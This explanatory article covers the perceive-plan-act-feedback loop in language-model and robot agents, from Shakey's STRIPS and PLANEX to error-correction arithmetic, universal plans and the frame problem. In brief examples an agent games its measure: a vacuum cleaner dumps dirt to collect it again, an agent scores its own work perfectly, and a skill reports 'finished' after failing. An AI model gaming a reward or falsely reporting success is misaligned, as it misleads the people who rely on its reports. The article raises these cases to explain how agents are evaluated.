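# The perception, planning, action and feedback loop in language-model agents, and the limits of hand-written rules for robots

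## What are the parts of an agent's loop?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A robot that tidies a kitchen is an agent, and so is a program that edits a company's software and tests the result. Since about 2022, engineers have built many agents around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some have put these models in charge of robots. These agents perceive, plan, act and check what happened, a cycle that goes back at least to a robot that researchers in California began developing in 1966.

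### A carton of milk

Most people in the field start from the definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook: an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An actuator is whatever produces an effect, such as a robot's motors or a program's commands to write files or send data over a network. Russell and Norvig concede that this deliberately loose definition would cover a pocket calculator, and that calling a calculator an agent would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The word becomes useful when a system has to make nontrivial decisions.

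Suppose the owner of a household robot with wheels, a camera and one arm asks it to put a carton of milk in the refrigerator. The *goal* is the condition the owner wants, which is the carton upright on a shelf and the door shut. The *state* is how the kitchen actually is, including everything the sensors have missed. An *observation* is the data from the sensors, which at the start is a photograph of a carton on the counter and a closed refrigerator. The space on the shelf is part of the state, but the photograph does not show it. A *plan* is a sequence of intended actions. An *action* is anything the agent does to change the state or to get a better view of it. *Feedback* is information about an action's result that can change the next action.

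The loop then runs as follows:

1. Take an observation.
2. Combine it with earlier observations into an estimate of the state.
3. Compare the estimate with the goal. If the goal appears to hold, stop. If no available action would help, stop and ask a person.
4. Make a plan, or revise the existing one, and pick the next action.
5. Carry out that action.
6. Go back to step 1, where the new observation serves as feedback on the action.

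In the kitchen, the first photograph shows the carton and the closed refrigerator door. A one-armed robot cannot pull a door handle while holding a carton, so the plan starts with opening the door. The robot drives to the refrigerator and pulls the handle. The next photograph shows the door open and a shelf full of jars. The plan had no step for jars, so step 4 adds one to push them aside. The robot does that, fetches the carton, sets it on the shelf and lets go. Another photograph shows the carton in place. The robot closes the door, the last photograph shows it shut, and the loop ends.

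Opening the door both cleared the way and revealed the jars. Some actions only reveal information. Russell and Norvig call this information gathering, and their example is a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing a busy road.

They also insist that the designer judge an agent by the states it brings about, never by its own opinion of its work, because an agent could otherwise achieve a perfect score by deluding itself. Even a measure based on the world can be exploited. If a designer rewards a vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can score highest by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it again. Rewarding a clean floor prevents this. By the same standard, a robot that says it has put the milk away has failed if the carton is lying on its side and leaking. But the robot has only its observations to go on, so the estimate it compares with the goal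 in step 3 can be wrong.

An agent's behaviour is a function f that takes the observations up to the present moment, o₁, o₂, … oₜ, and returns the next action, aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, … oₜ). The textbook's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its current square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule uses only the latest observation. The milk robot also needs earlier ones, because once the door is shut again, only an old photograph shows how full the shelf was.

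### The same loop in a program repair

A software agent goes through the same steps without a body. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might fix a bug in a program's login code. It might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, correct an error that a style checker flagged, and run the tests one more time. Test results take the place of camera images, the edit is the action, and the next test run is the feedback. The state is what the program would do with every possible input, and the tests cover only some of those inputs, just as a photograph from the doorway shows only part of a kitchen.

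Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex keeps going as long as its language model issues further commands. The turn ends when the model instead produces a message to the user, which may be a report that the work is finished or a question. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives an example of an agent stopping to ask a question. The agent is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. It has no record of the limit, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's policy. In both systems the model's own output normally ends the loop, which is a weaker stopping condition than a measurement showing that the goal has been met.

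According to Russell and Norvig, the difficulty of an environment depends on how complicated the relationship is between what the agent does, what it then observes, and what counts as success. A physical robot can therefore have an easier job than a software program. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt may work under constant lighting, see only known kinds of parts, and have only two possible actions, accept or reject. A program that gathers news from the internet has to handle sources that fail without warning and new ones that appear.

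### Shakey, and "sense, plan, act"

The robot from California was Shakey, which a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. Two of its builders describe it in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) as the first system to join artificial intelligence software to physical hardware. Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. Its computer stood elsewhere and sent it commands by radio.

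*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports, which show how the builders divided the work in the second, more capable version, completed in 1971.

The robot's vision was a set of narrow routines, none of which described a whole scene. One worked out the robot's own position, another checked whether a path was clear, and another found the exact location of a box. The last routine aimed the camera at where the box should be, erased the part of the image above the line where the wall met the floor, and divided the rest into regions. It then identified the floor region, looked for the corners where the box touched the floor, and wrote the coordinates into the world model.

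Shakey's world model was a list of statements in formal logic, for example that object 1 was in room 2 or that door 1 was open. This list was the robot's estimate of the state, and every other part of the software read from it or wrote to it.

A program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) did the planning. It used a set of *operators*, each of which described one action in three parts: a precondition that had to hold beforehand, a list of statements to delete from the model because the action would make them false, and a list of statements to add because the action would make them true. In a small example from Nilsson, the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, door 1 connects the two rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1.

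STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. It could not prove from the model that any box was in room 1, so it searched for an operator that would add that statement and found "push an object through a door". That operator's precondition is that the robot and the box are in the same room. They were not, so getting the robot into room 2 became a new, smaller goal. "Go through a door" would achieve it, and its precondition already held. STRIPS then applied the two operators in order, deleting and adding statements in the model, until it could prove the original goal. The finished plan was to go through door 1 into room 2, then push the box through door 1 into room 1.

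The program worked out the order of the steps, using operators that people had written. A version of STRIPS for the milk example would need operators for opening a refrigerator, grasping a carton and setting it down, and somebody would have to think of the conditions for each one in advance.

The motor routines came in two layers. The lower one held elementary commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera. The upper one held ready-made packages, such as going through a doorway or pushing an object. These packages called on the elementary commands and on vision as needed. Roboticists now usually call such packages *skills*. STRIPS planned only in terms of the packages.

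By the mid-1980s, as Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, the dominant view was that a mobile robot's control system should divide this work among three parts. The first turns raw sensor data into a world model, the second turns the model and a goal into a plan, and the third carries out the plan. Researchers called this sense-plan-act. In Gat's description, information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors, and researchers considered the last stage easy and no more interesting than running a finished computer program. This description is not entirely fair to Shakey, since an executive program called PLANEX monitored each plan as the robot carried it out. Murphy (2019), in *Architectures for Autonomy*, still lists sense, plan and act among the basic elements of robot intelligence, with "learn" as a fourth.

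### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

When a language model does the planning, programmers don't have to write operators. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers tune these on an enormous body of text until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The model takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which are typically words or pieces of words, and produces more, one at a time. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that convinced many researchers of the method's promise, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026). The training text includes plenty about kitchens, so a model can write a sensible order of steps for putting milk away even though no programmer has described a refrigerator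 to it.

The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Bolin lists what Codex puts there: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, current permissions, the working folder, the user's request, and every command so far with its output. Each call is independent, so Codex resends the whole record every time. For the milk robot, the record would hold the owner's request, the list of skills, and the photographs and results to date. This record is the sequence of observations in the formula above on which the next action depends, and the context window limits its length. When the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits a detail, such as the jars on the shelf, the detail can no longer affect what the model does unless something restores it. Anthropic's *Scaling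 Managed Agents* describes one remedy, which is to keep a complete log outside the context window so that the surrounding software can retrieve earlier events.

Many language models now take images as well as text. A *general-purpose model* is one of these that has not been trained specifically to control robots. Given a photograph of the kitchen, it can answer that the door should come first, but its answer is text, which can't drive a motor by itself.

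A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, closes part of that gap. Its developers take a model that handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it produces movements directly. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to be called a VLA. To supply the recordings, human operators had steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. According to Lee, RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image, and returned a short string of numbers that specified the gripper's position, its angle, and how far it should open. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received the same instruction with a new image, and this repeated perhaps dozens of times for one task. The loop is the same as in the milk example, but the steps are much smaller. A general-purpose model might choose "pick up the carton" as one action, whereas a VLA chooses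 a movement of a few inches.

Either kind of model needs software around it, which engineers call the *harness*, to supply its input and act on its output. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, traces the word to the gear that directs an animal's strength, and distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, websites or other surroundings in which the agent acts. Usage varies even within Anthropic, whose account of trustworthy agents applies the word to the instructions and guardrails a model works under, while its engineers use it for the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests. The engineers' sense is more useful for robots. For example, when the model writes a request to open the refrigerator, the harness recognises the request, starts the matching skill, waits, takes a new photograph, adds it to the record and calls the model again.

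This surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Liu cites a test on short programming problems in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% when it answered once and 95.1% in a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it solved more than the newer GPT-4 did when answering once. Both models are long out of date, and feedback on programming problems is quicker and clearer than feedback on a robot's work in a kitchen, so we can't predict from this gain how much a robot would benefit from a similar loop.

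The basic design of a harness isn't specific to software tasks. In the system that Anthropic's engineers built, the harness calls every tool with a name and an input, and gets text back. If the machine running the tool crashes, the harness reports the crash to the model as an error, and the model can try again. A harness could call a robot's skill the same way. The skill's output would then matter a lot, because a new photograph of the shelf gives the model far more information than the word "finished".

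## Why must an agent look again after it acts?

Shakey's motor routines wrote any new information into the world model. With a few exceptions, Nilsson records, they returned neither answers nor error messages to the program that had called them, so that program had to check the model to confirm that conditions were right before it took the next step.

A system that works this way is *closed loop* because it chooses each action based on the last result. An *open-loop* system follows a fixed sequence without checking the results. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on control engineering, defines a closed loop as two systems that influence each other in a cycle, and an open loop as what remains when that cycle is cut anywhere. A thermostat is closed loop because the room's temperature controls the heater, which changes the temperature. A toaster on a timer is open loop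 because it runs for the set time even if thin bread starts to burn.

### Three things a plan cannot settle in advance

An agent must look again after it acts because its actions may fail, its first look may miss something that matters, and other things may move while it works. The milk robot faces all three problems. Its gripper may close on the carton and slip. Its first photograph can't show the jars behind the refrigerator door. While it drives across the kitchen, the owner may pick up the carton and pour a glass.

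Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, describe the same difficulties for a mobile robot making office deliveries. Its information may be out of date, incomplete or uncertain, and its actions may fail for many reasons. Any one of these problems is enough reason to look again. Even a robot with a perfect gripper may have jars hidden from its view, and a complete photograph of the kitchen becomes outdated once someone rearranges the room. Gat points out that planning also takes time, so the world may have changed before the robot takes its first step.

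### One hundred moves down a corridor

Some simple arithmetic shows how much looking is worth. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor in 100 short moves. Each move comes out too long or too short by a random amount, typically 1 cm, and the errors are independent of one another. ("Typically" here means the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

If the robot makes 100 moves without looking, each with a typical error of 1 cm, its errors partly cancel because some moves are too long and others too short. The squares of the typical errors add up to 100 × 1² = 100, so the typical error at the end is √100 = 10 cm. After 400 moves it would be 20 cm.

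Now let the robot measure its error e(t) after each move and take a fraction k of it off the next one. That move adds a fresh random error w, so

e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t) + w.

Once the error has settled, its average square V is the same before and after a move, so V = (1 − k)²V + 1. The typical error is therefore √V = 1/√(1 − (1 − k)²) cm. For k = 0.5 that is about 1.15 cm, however far the robot drives. For k = 1 it is 1 cm, because only the error from the latest move is still uncorrected.

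The benefit is larger when the errors are all in the same direction. A worn wheel that makes every move 0.5 cm short leaves the blind robot 50 cm short after 100 moves, because the errors never cancel. If the robot looks after each move and corrects with k = 0.5, the shortfall settles at 0.5/k, or 1 cm. FBSwiki notes that a remaining error is a general property of corrections that are simply proportional to the current error. Engineers remove it by adding a second correction based on the accumulated past error.

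So far the robot's sensor has been perfect. If each reading is off by a typical amount s, the robot also corrects for errors that aren't there, and the typical error becomes √((1 + k²s²)/(1 − (1 − k)²)). With a poor sensor (s = 5 cm), a robot that corrects the full measured error each time (k = 1) has a typical error of 5.1 cm. For the first 25 moves, its error would be smaller if it ignored the sensor. Smaller corrections help because they average over many readings. The best choice is k ≈ 0.18, which still gives a typical error of 2.35 cm, so a robot that needs to be within 1 cm needs better hardware.

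Late readings cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the sensor is exact again, but each correction uses the reading from one move earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1) + w.

Suppose k = 1 and no new errors occur. The robot is 8 cm too far forward, and its previous reading was also 8 cm. It moves back 8 cm and is on target, but the next correction uses the old reading of 8 cm, so the robot ends up 8 cm too far back. It then swings forever between 8 cm forward and 8 cm back. With a fresh reading, the same k would have removed the error in one move.

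The general limit comes from solutions in which the error is multiplied by some number z at every move. Putting that into the equation gives z² − z + k = 0. The two solutions for z multiply to k, and once k is above 1/4 they are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings from side to side. The swings die away only if √k is less than 1, so k must stay below 1 when the reading is one move old. With a fresh reading, anything below 2 is stable. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the general formula for where oscillation begins, which yields the same 1/4 for a delay of one move and 4/27, about 0.15, for a delay of two. With two moves of delay, the limit for stability drops to about 0.62.

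The table gives the typical error in centimetres after many moves.

| Fraction corrected (k) | Exact, fresh reading | Fresh reading, off by 5 cm | Exact reading, one move old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3.11 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.10 | grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 8.74 | grows without limit |
| 2 | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |

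A robot with slow or poor information should therefore make small corrections. This matters for language models because a model that takes several seconds to answer is choosing an action based on a scene that is several seconds old. The arithmetic also assumes that a later move can undo an earlier error, as when a robot corrects its position in a corridor, but some errors, such as spilling milk, can't be undone.

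The robot doesn't need to look after every move, either. Shakey's model included an estimate of the error in the robot's position, which the software increased after every motion. When the error estimate passed a set tolerance, a vision routine photographed a nearby landmark such as a doorjamb, worked out the robot's actual position, and reset the estimate. With the same method, the corridor robot could make 25 moves between looks if it could tolerate a typical error of 5 cm.

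### How PLANEX kept its place in a plan

Plans made of logical statements go wrong less gradually. STRIPS, Shakey's planner, proved that each plan would reach the goal, but the proof applied only to its model of the world. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, considered robots whose software can't fully represent their surroundings. He distinguished the external world from the robot's model of it, and an action from the robot's description of that action. "Push the box through the door" always works in the model because the description includes the result, but on a real floor the box can slip off the push bar. Munson therefore held that these robots must monitor their plans as they carry them out.

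PLANEX, the program that did this for Shakey, first worked out a list of statements for each step of the plan. The list contained everything that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work from that point: the step's own preconditions, plus anything that a later step or the goal needed and that no step in between would provide. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains what happened before each action:

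1. PLANEX compared the lists with the current world model, starting from the goal and working backwards.
2. If the goal's own list held, the task was complete.
3. Otherwise, PLANEX carried out the step with the latest list that held.
4. If no list held, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

Because the search began at the end, PLANEX skipped any step that had become unnecessary. If a step failed and changed nothing important, the conditions on its list still held, so PLANEX tried the step again. When it had to replan, it gave STRIPS each of the lists as a possible target. One or two extra steps were then often enough to return to the original plan.

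Fikes traced how he expected this to work on a task of bringing three boxes together. The robot's model of the world is wrong in three ways. Box 1 is already beside box 2, not where the model places it. A fifth box, missing from the model, stands in the robot's path. The door to the next room, which contains box 3, is shut, although the model lists it as open. STRIPS produces six steps: go to box 1, push it to box 2, go to the next room, go to box 3, push it back through the door, and push it to box 2.

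The robot sets off, bumps into the fifth box, backs away, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX issues the same step again, and the robot now goes around the box. It reaches the place where box 1 should be and touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects the model. The model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side, so PLANEX skips the push. The robot then reaches the door and finds it shut. None of the lists of conditions is met any more, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch box 3, and PLANEX then resumes the original plan at its last step.

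A later version could also swap one object for another. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) replaced the particular boxes and doors in a plan with variables, which PLANEX could fill in differently as circumstances changed. In their imaginary example, a robot plans to push a box under a window, finds another box already there, and uses that one instead. The group also filmed a real test in which they put a box in front of a doorway that Shakey was about to use. PLANEX was to take the robot through a different room by filling in the same plan with other doors, without calling STRIPS.

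The method was weak because PLANEX checked its lists only against the model, never against the room, and depended on other routines to notice and record a surprise. For that filmed test, the model listed the contents of every room but one as known, and the programmers used this to decide when the robot should take pictures. A box left in a "known" room could go unnoticed until Shakey ran into it. SRI's later planning system, SIPE, had the same gap. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) assumed that new information would reach the monitor already in the form of logical statements, so something else had to extract those statements from a photograph.

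An agent will keep repeating a failed action if the failure isn't recorded in its model of the world, because the same conditions trigger the same action. Shakey's motor routines had a safeguard that stopped a routine when its actions were making no progress. The simplest version the robot's builders considered would have counted how often the routine had already tried each action.

### Gat's case against one-way control

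Gat writes that by 1985 the weakness of open-loop execution in one-way sense-plan-act designs was becoming clear. When one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried on with the next steps in a situation they weren't meant for. He calls the result "running researcher syndrome", in which the robot takes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press the emergency stop.

Gat traces this to stored information that no longer matches the world. That information includes the model and the plan, but also the robot's place in the plan. A robot about to start step 5 relies on steps 1 to 4 having worked, even if it has no record of checking them. PLANEX avoided this mistake by working out its place again before every action.

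Sensors aren't good enough for the opposite extreme, which is to store as little as possible. Some researchers in the 1980s tried this, on the principle that the world is its own best model. Gat shows the problem with a robot that steers by ultrasound. A smooth wall can reflect the pulse away like a mirror, so the robot doesn't detect the wall and drives into it. It would do better to remember that there was a wall a moment ago. The corridor robot with the 5 cm sensor also does best when it gives each new reading some weight, but not full weight.

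Gat also accepts that no routine on a real robot will work every time, so he recommends designing routines to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they should always detect when they have failed. For the milk robot, a grasping skill that sometimes drops the carton is tolerable if it reliably detects the empty gripper. A skill that drops the carton less often but always returns "finished" could do more harm, because the robot would continue to the shelf with an empty gripper and then close the door.

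### When a robot can safely work blind

Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, calls a system *reactive* if it responds dynamically to changes in its environment. A robot that follows a plan without checking that its actions have their intended effects is not reactive. By this definition, a robot can plan and still be reactive, as long as it checks those effects. Kaelbling says a robot doesn't need to be reactive for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

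In a factory cell, an arm that drills the same holes in the same metal part all day can work without looking at the part. A fixture clamps every part in the same place, so its position is already known. A fence keeps people out, so nothing moves unless the cell moves it. The arm is also very repeatable. If each of 100 moves added an independent error of 0.1 mm, the typical total would be 1 mm, which is acceptable where the job allows 3 mm. Even this arm usually has sensors in its joints and corrects its own motors many times a second, so it is open loop only with respect to the part.

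This works as long as the fixture holds each part in the correct position. If a worker loads a part backwards, the arm will drill the holes in the wrong places, and it will do the same to every other part loaded that way. A cheap switch that closes only when the part sits correctly would prevent this, provided the arm checked it once before drilling each part.

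## Why can't programmers write a rule for every situation a robot meets?

The switch in the drilling cell works through a hand-written rule, a condition and a response that a programmer fixed in advance. If the part sits correctly, the arm drills, and otherwise it stops. One rule is enough because little else can go wrong in the cell, which is more orderly than a kitchen.

### The milk task written as rules

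A *state machine* is a common way to organise such rules. The programmer divides the task into stages, and in each stage the robot's checks decide what it does and which stage comes next. (Engineers call these stages "states", which is a different use of the word from the state of the kitchen.) A small one for the milk robot might look like this:

| Stage | Check | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
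| 1. Open the refrigerator | Door shut | Pull the handle | 1 |
| | Door open | Drive to the counter | 2 |
| 2. Fetch the carton | Gripper empty, carton in view | Grasp the carton | 2 |
| | Gripper empty, no carton in view | Ask a person | Stop |
| | Gripper full | Drive to the refrigerator | 3 |
| 3. Put it away | Space on the shelf | Set the carton down | 4 |
| | No space on the shelf | Ask a person | Stop |
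| 4. Close the refrigerator | Door open | Push the door | 4 |
| | Door shut | None | Finished |

This version handles a failed grasp, because the robot stays in stage 2 and tries again. But if the carton slips out on the way to the refrigerator, nothing in stage 3 checks the gripper, so the robot goes through the steps of setting the carton down with an empty gripper and closes the door. If the refrigerator has a child lock, the robot pulls the handle forever. A programmer can fix each fault by adding a row, but only after someone has thought of it.

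Shakey's pushing routine was a table of this kind. Nilsson records that the routine tested for its goal and for various errors, acted, and then repeated the tests. It stopped if the box was close enough to its destination, if the robot had pushed it too far, if the push bar met hard resistance, or if the front whisker lost contact. The robot then always backed up two feet to free its whiskers.

The table fixes the order of the steps. An operator for STRIPS, Shakey's planner, describes a single step and leaves the order to the program. One for putting the carton on the shelf could be:

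- Preconditions: the robot is at the refrigerator, the door is open, the gripper holds the carton, and the shelf has space.
- Delete: the gripper holds the carton; the shelf has space.
- Add: the carton is on the shelf; the gripper is empty.

The shelf may well have space left after the carton goes in. But *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) puts a statement on an action's delete list if it *might* no longer be true after the action, so the planner can't assume there is room for a second carton until the robot looks again.

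### A billion situations

Suppose a robot's software represents a kitchen with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open or a person is nearby. These combine in 2³⁰ ways, or 1,073,741,824. A programmer who wrote a rule for each combination, at one per second without a break, would need 34 years, and a 31st feature would double the time.

A program could write the rules instead. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, described a planner that takes a goal but no starting point, and works out a reaction for every situation it anticipates. The robot then observes its situation, finds the matching reaction in this "universal plan" and carries it out. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking toy blocks while a baby knocks them down.

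Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be far too big, however they were produced. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions the robot can carry out immediately. With *n* yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. With *a* actuators that are each on or off, there are 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation, so the number of different universal plans is 2ᵃ raised to the power 2ⁿ.

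Suppose an engineer builds the plan as a circuit of g gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the circuit's 2g + a inputs can come from any of g + n signals, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. Different plans need different circuits, so g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ to provide enough circuits for every plan. For a typical plan with one actuator, Ginsberg's formula gives about 20 million gates for 30 sensors, which would fit on a modern chip, but about 10¹⁶ for 60 sensors, which is too many to fit.

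Chapman, who had helped to build a game-playing program that Ginsberg also criticised, replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989). He pointed out that Ginsberg's count applies to *arbitrary* functions. By the same argument, a computer could never process business records, because an arbitrary function of many records also needs an exponentially large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit.

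Chapman demonstrated this on Ginsberg's own example, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks already have more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copied a stack in a scene of 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its decision-making part was a circuit of 152 gates. It kept a few movable markers on the image. One marked the block to copy next, and another marked a block with the same letter elsewhere. If other blocks lay on top of that one, Blockhead moved them to the table, regardless of what they were. Then it added the block to the new stack and moved the first marker up by one. Almost all of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements differ in ways that don't affect the next move.

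But much of the work had gone into the vision system, which could find a block with a given letter on request. Chapman acknowledged that this system was a simulation that read the program's own record of the blocks directly. Ginsberg had already made a related complaint about an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem, in which sensors reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. A program with sensors like those can be expected to need few rules. Chapman was right that nothing about a particular task follows from the count, but as Ginsberg pointed out, somebody still has to find features that make the rules short and build sensors for them.

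Ginsberg doubted that such features exist for ordinary life. If the baby keeps moving the first block while he fetches the second, he might carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on whose baby it is, which a sensor for blocks would not detect.

Using variables also reduces the number of rules needed, because one rule can apply to many objects. For example, "If something is on top of the block you need, move it" covers every pair of blocks. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, calculated that N blocks can produce about Nᴺ situations, but his universal plans grow only in proportion to N³, so doubling the number of blocks makes a plan about eight times as large.

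Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later proved that this can't work for every kind of task. They considered universal plans whose size and time to choose an action grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some planning problems have no such plan that always reaches the goal when the goal is reachable. Their proof encodes a notoriously hard family of logic puzzles as planning problems, so that a small, fast plan would also solve the puzzles quickly. The result still holds if the plans can use variables, and even if no action makes a fact false.

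A universal plan is easy to make if it can be either large or slow. A huge decision tree is fast because it checks each feature at most once. A small but slow alternative is to make a new plan after every step and carry out only its first action. The planner must then always find a shortest plan, because otherwise each new plan could begin by undoing the previous action, and the robot might never reach the goal. The theorem also allows for easy tasks. If a program can find the shortest plan quickly, a small, fast universal plan exists.

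By the end of their dispute, Schoppers and Ginsberg were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described universal plans as stored reactions that use memory to save time. Ginsberg had never denied that programmers could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. He argued that a robot must also be able to make a new plan when an unlikely situation occurs, or its designers' decisions will limit it permanently.

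Builders of real robots reached a similar view. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, which describes a later SRI robot called Flakey, gives the example of a trip to the airport. A complete plan would need a branch for every possible traffic jam, and the traveller would never use most of those branches. Flakey's programmers instead wrote procedures, each with a condition for when it was useful, and the robot filled in the details of each step only when it reached that step.

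### What an action leaves unchanged

Even in a small kitchen where nothing unexpected happens, a robot that reasons in formal logic also needs to be told what its actions leave unchanged. *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this problem to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and explains it with two rules: an object has the new colour after you paint it, and the new position after you move it. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. The robot can't conclude that the object is still blue, because the rules don't specify that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

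The answer doesn't follow logically, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These additions are called *frame axioms*, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid writing huge numbers of them.

A robot with 50 possible actions and 200 facts about the kitchen has 10,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts, 250 pairs need a rule describing the change. The other 9,750 need a frame axiom, which is a rule stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged. For example, one frame axiom would state that opening the refrigerator doesn't move the toaster. Adding another action that changes five facts would require 195 more frame axioms.

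People instead assume by default that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this default, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. If you conclude that an object kept its colour when someone moved it, and then learn that they moved it into a pot of paint, you have to withdraw that conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow withdrawal, but these had problems too. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A simple version of the default made it just as reasonable to conclude that the gun had become unloaded during the wait as that the victim had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

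STRIPS needed a solution long before that. Fikes and Nilsson report that an earlier planner, which relied on logical proof alone, could solve only trivial tasks because of the frame problem. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, they recall turning to "ad hoc" methods out of frustration. They used logic to describe each situation, but not to represent the effects of actions. When STRIPS applied an operator, it copied everything in the model that wasn't on the delete list. The robot above would therefore need about 250 entries and no frame axioms.

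But the lists have to be complete. Anything the programmer forgets to delete stays in the model as a false statement, and any later step of the plan can depend on it. Fikes and Nilsson admitted that a programmer may not be able to name every statement to delete. For instance, if two boxes have neighboring positions in the model, the program may derive and store the statement that they are next to each other. Moving one box makes that statement false, but the operator for moving a box can't list every such conclusion. Fikes and Nilsson therefore had the program record which basic facts each derived statement depended on, and discard the statement when any of those facts was deleted. This works for statements derived from facts in the model, but it can't help with facts that nobody entered.

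### Preconditions and side effects without end

To open a refrigerator, a robot must be within reach of the handle, the door must be unlocked, no chair can be standing in front of it, and the handle must not be loose. McCarthy's best-known example of such conditions is a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. No driver checks for potatoes, but their absence is a condition for starting the car. The *qualification problem* is that a programmer can't think of every condition, and a robot that had to check even the ones the programmer did think of might never touch the door.

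In *Circumscription*, McCarthy proposed a formal way for a program to jump to conclusions, by assuming that the only objects with some property are the ones it can show to have it. The programmer can then write that a door opens when pulled unless something is abnormal about it, and the program treats the door as normal unless its facts imply otherwise. The robot can therefore act without a complete list of exceptions.

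The default will sometimes be wrong, and then the robot has to notice. A photograph of a door that is still shut shows that something went wrong, but not why. The robot should pull harder if the seal is sticky, but not if the door is locked or the handle is loose.

Programmers also can't list every side effect of an action, which is known as the *ramification problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot updates its record of the cup's position, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A programmer can add a rule that contents move with their container. That rule covers the spoon but not a saucer stuck to the bottom of the cup or a stack of plates the cup was holding up.

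Most programs of this kind update the facts they expect to change and leave the rest alone, which the researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could know that it had updated enough, and compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Relevance depends on the task, so telling the robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't solve the problem. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now available to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf underneath is now exposed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the task would themselves need rules about which features are relevant, and so on without end.

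McDermott argued that a robot doesn't need to be perfect, because people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do. Fodor replied that this still doesn't explain how to decide which consequences a robot can ignore. For an engineer, McDermott's answer is often good enough. A robot that overlooks the spoon can pick it up after seeing it fall, but the same mistake with a knife could injure someone.

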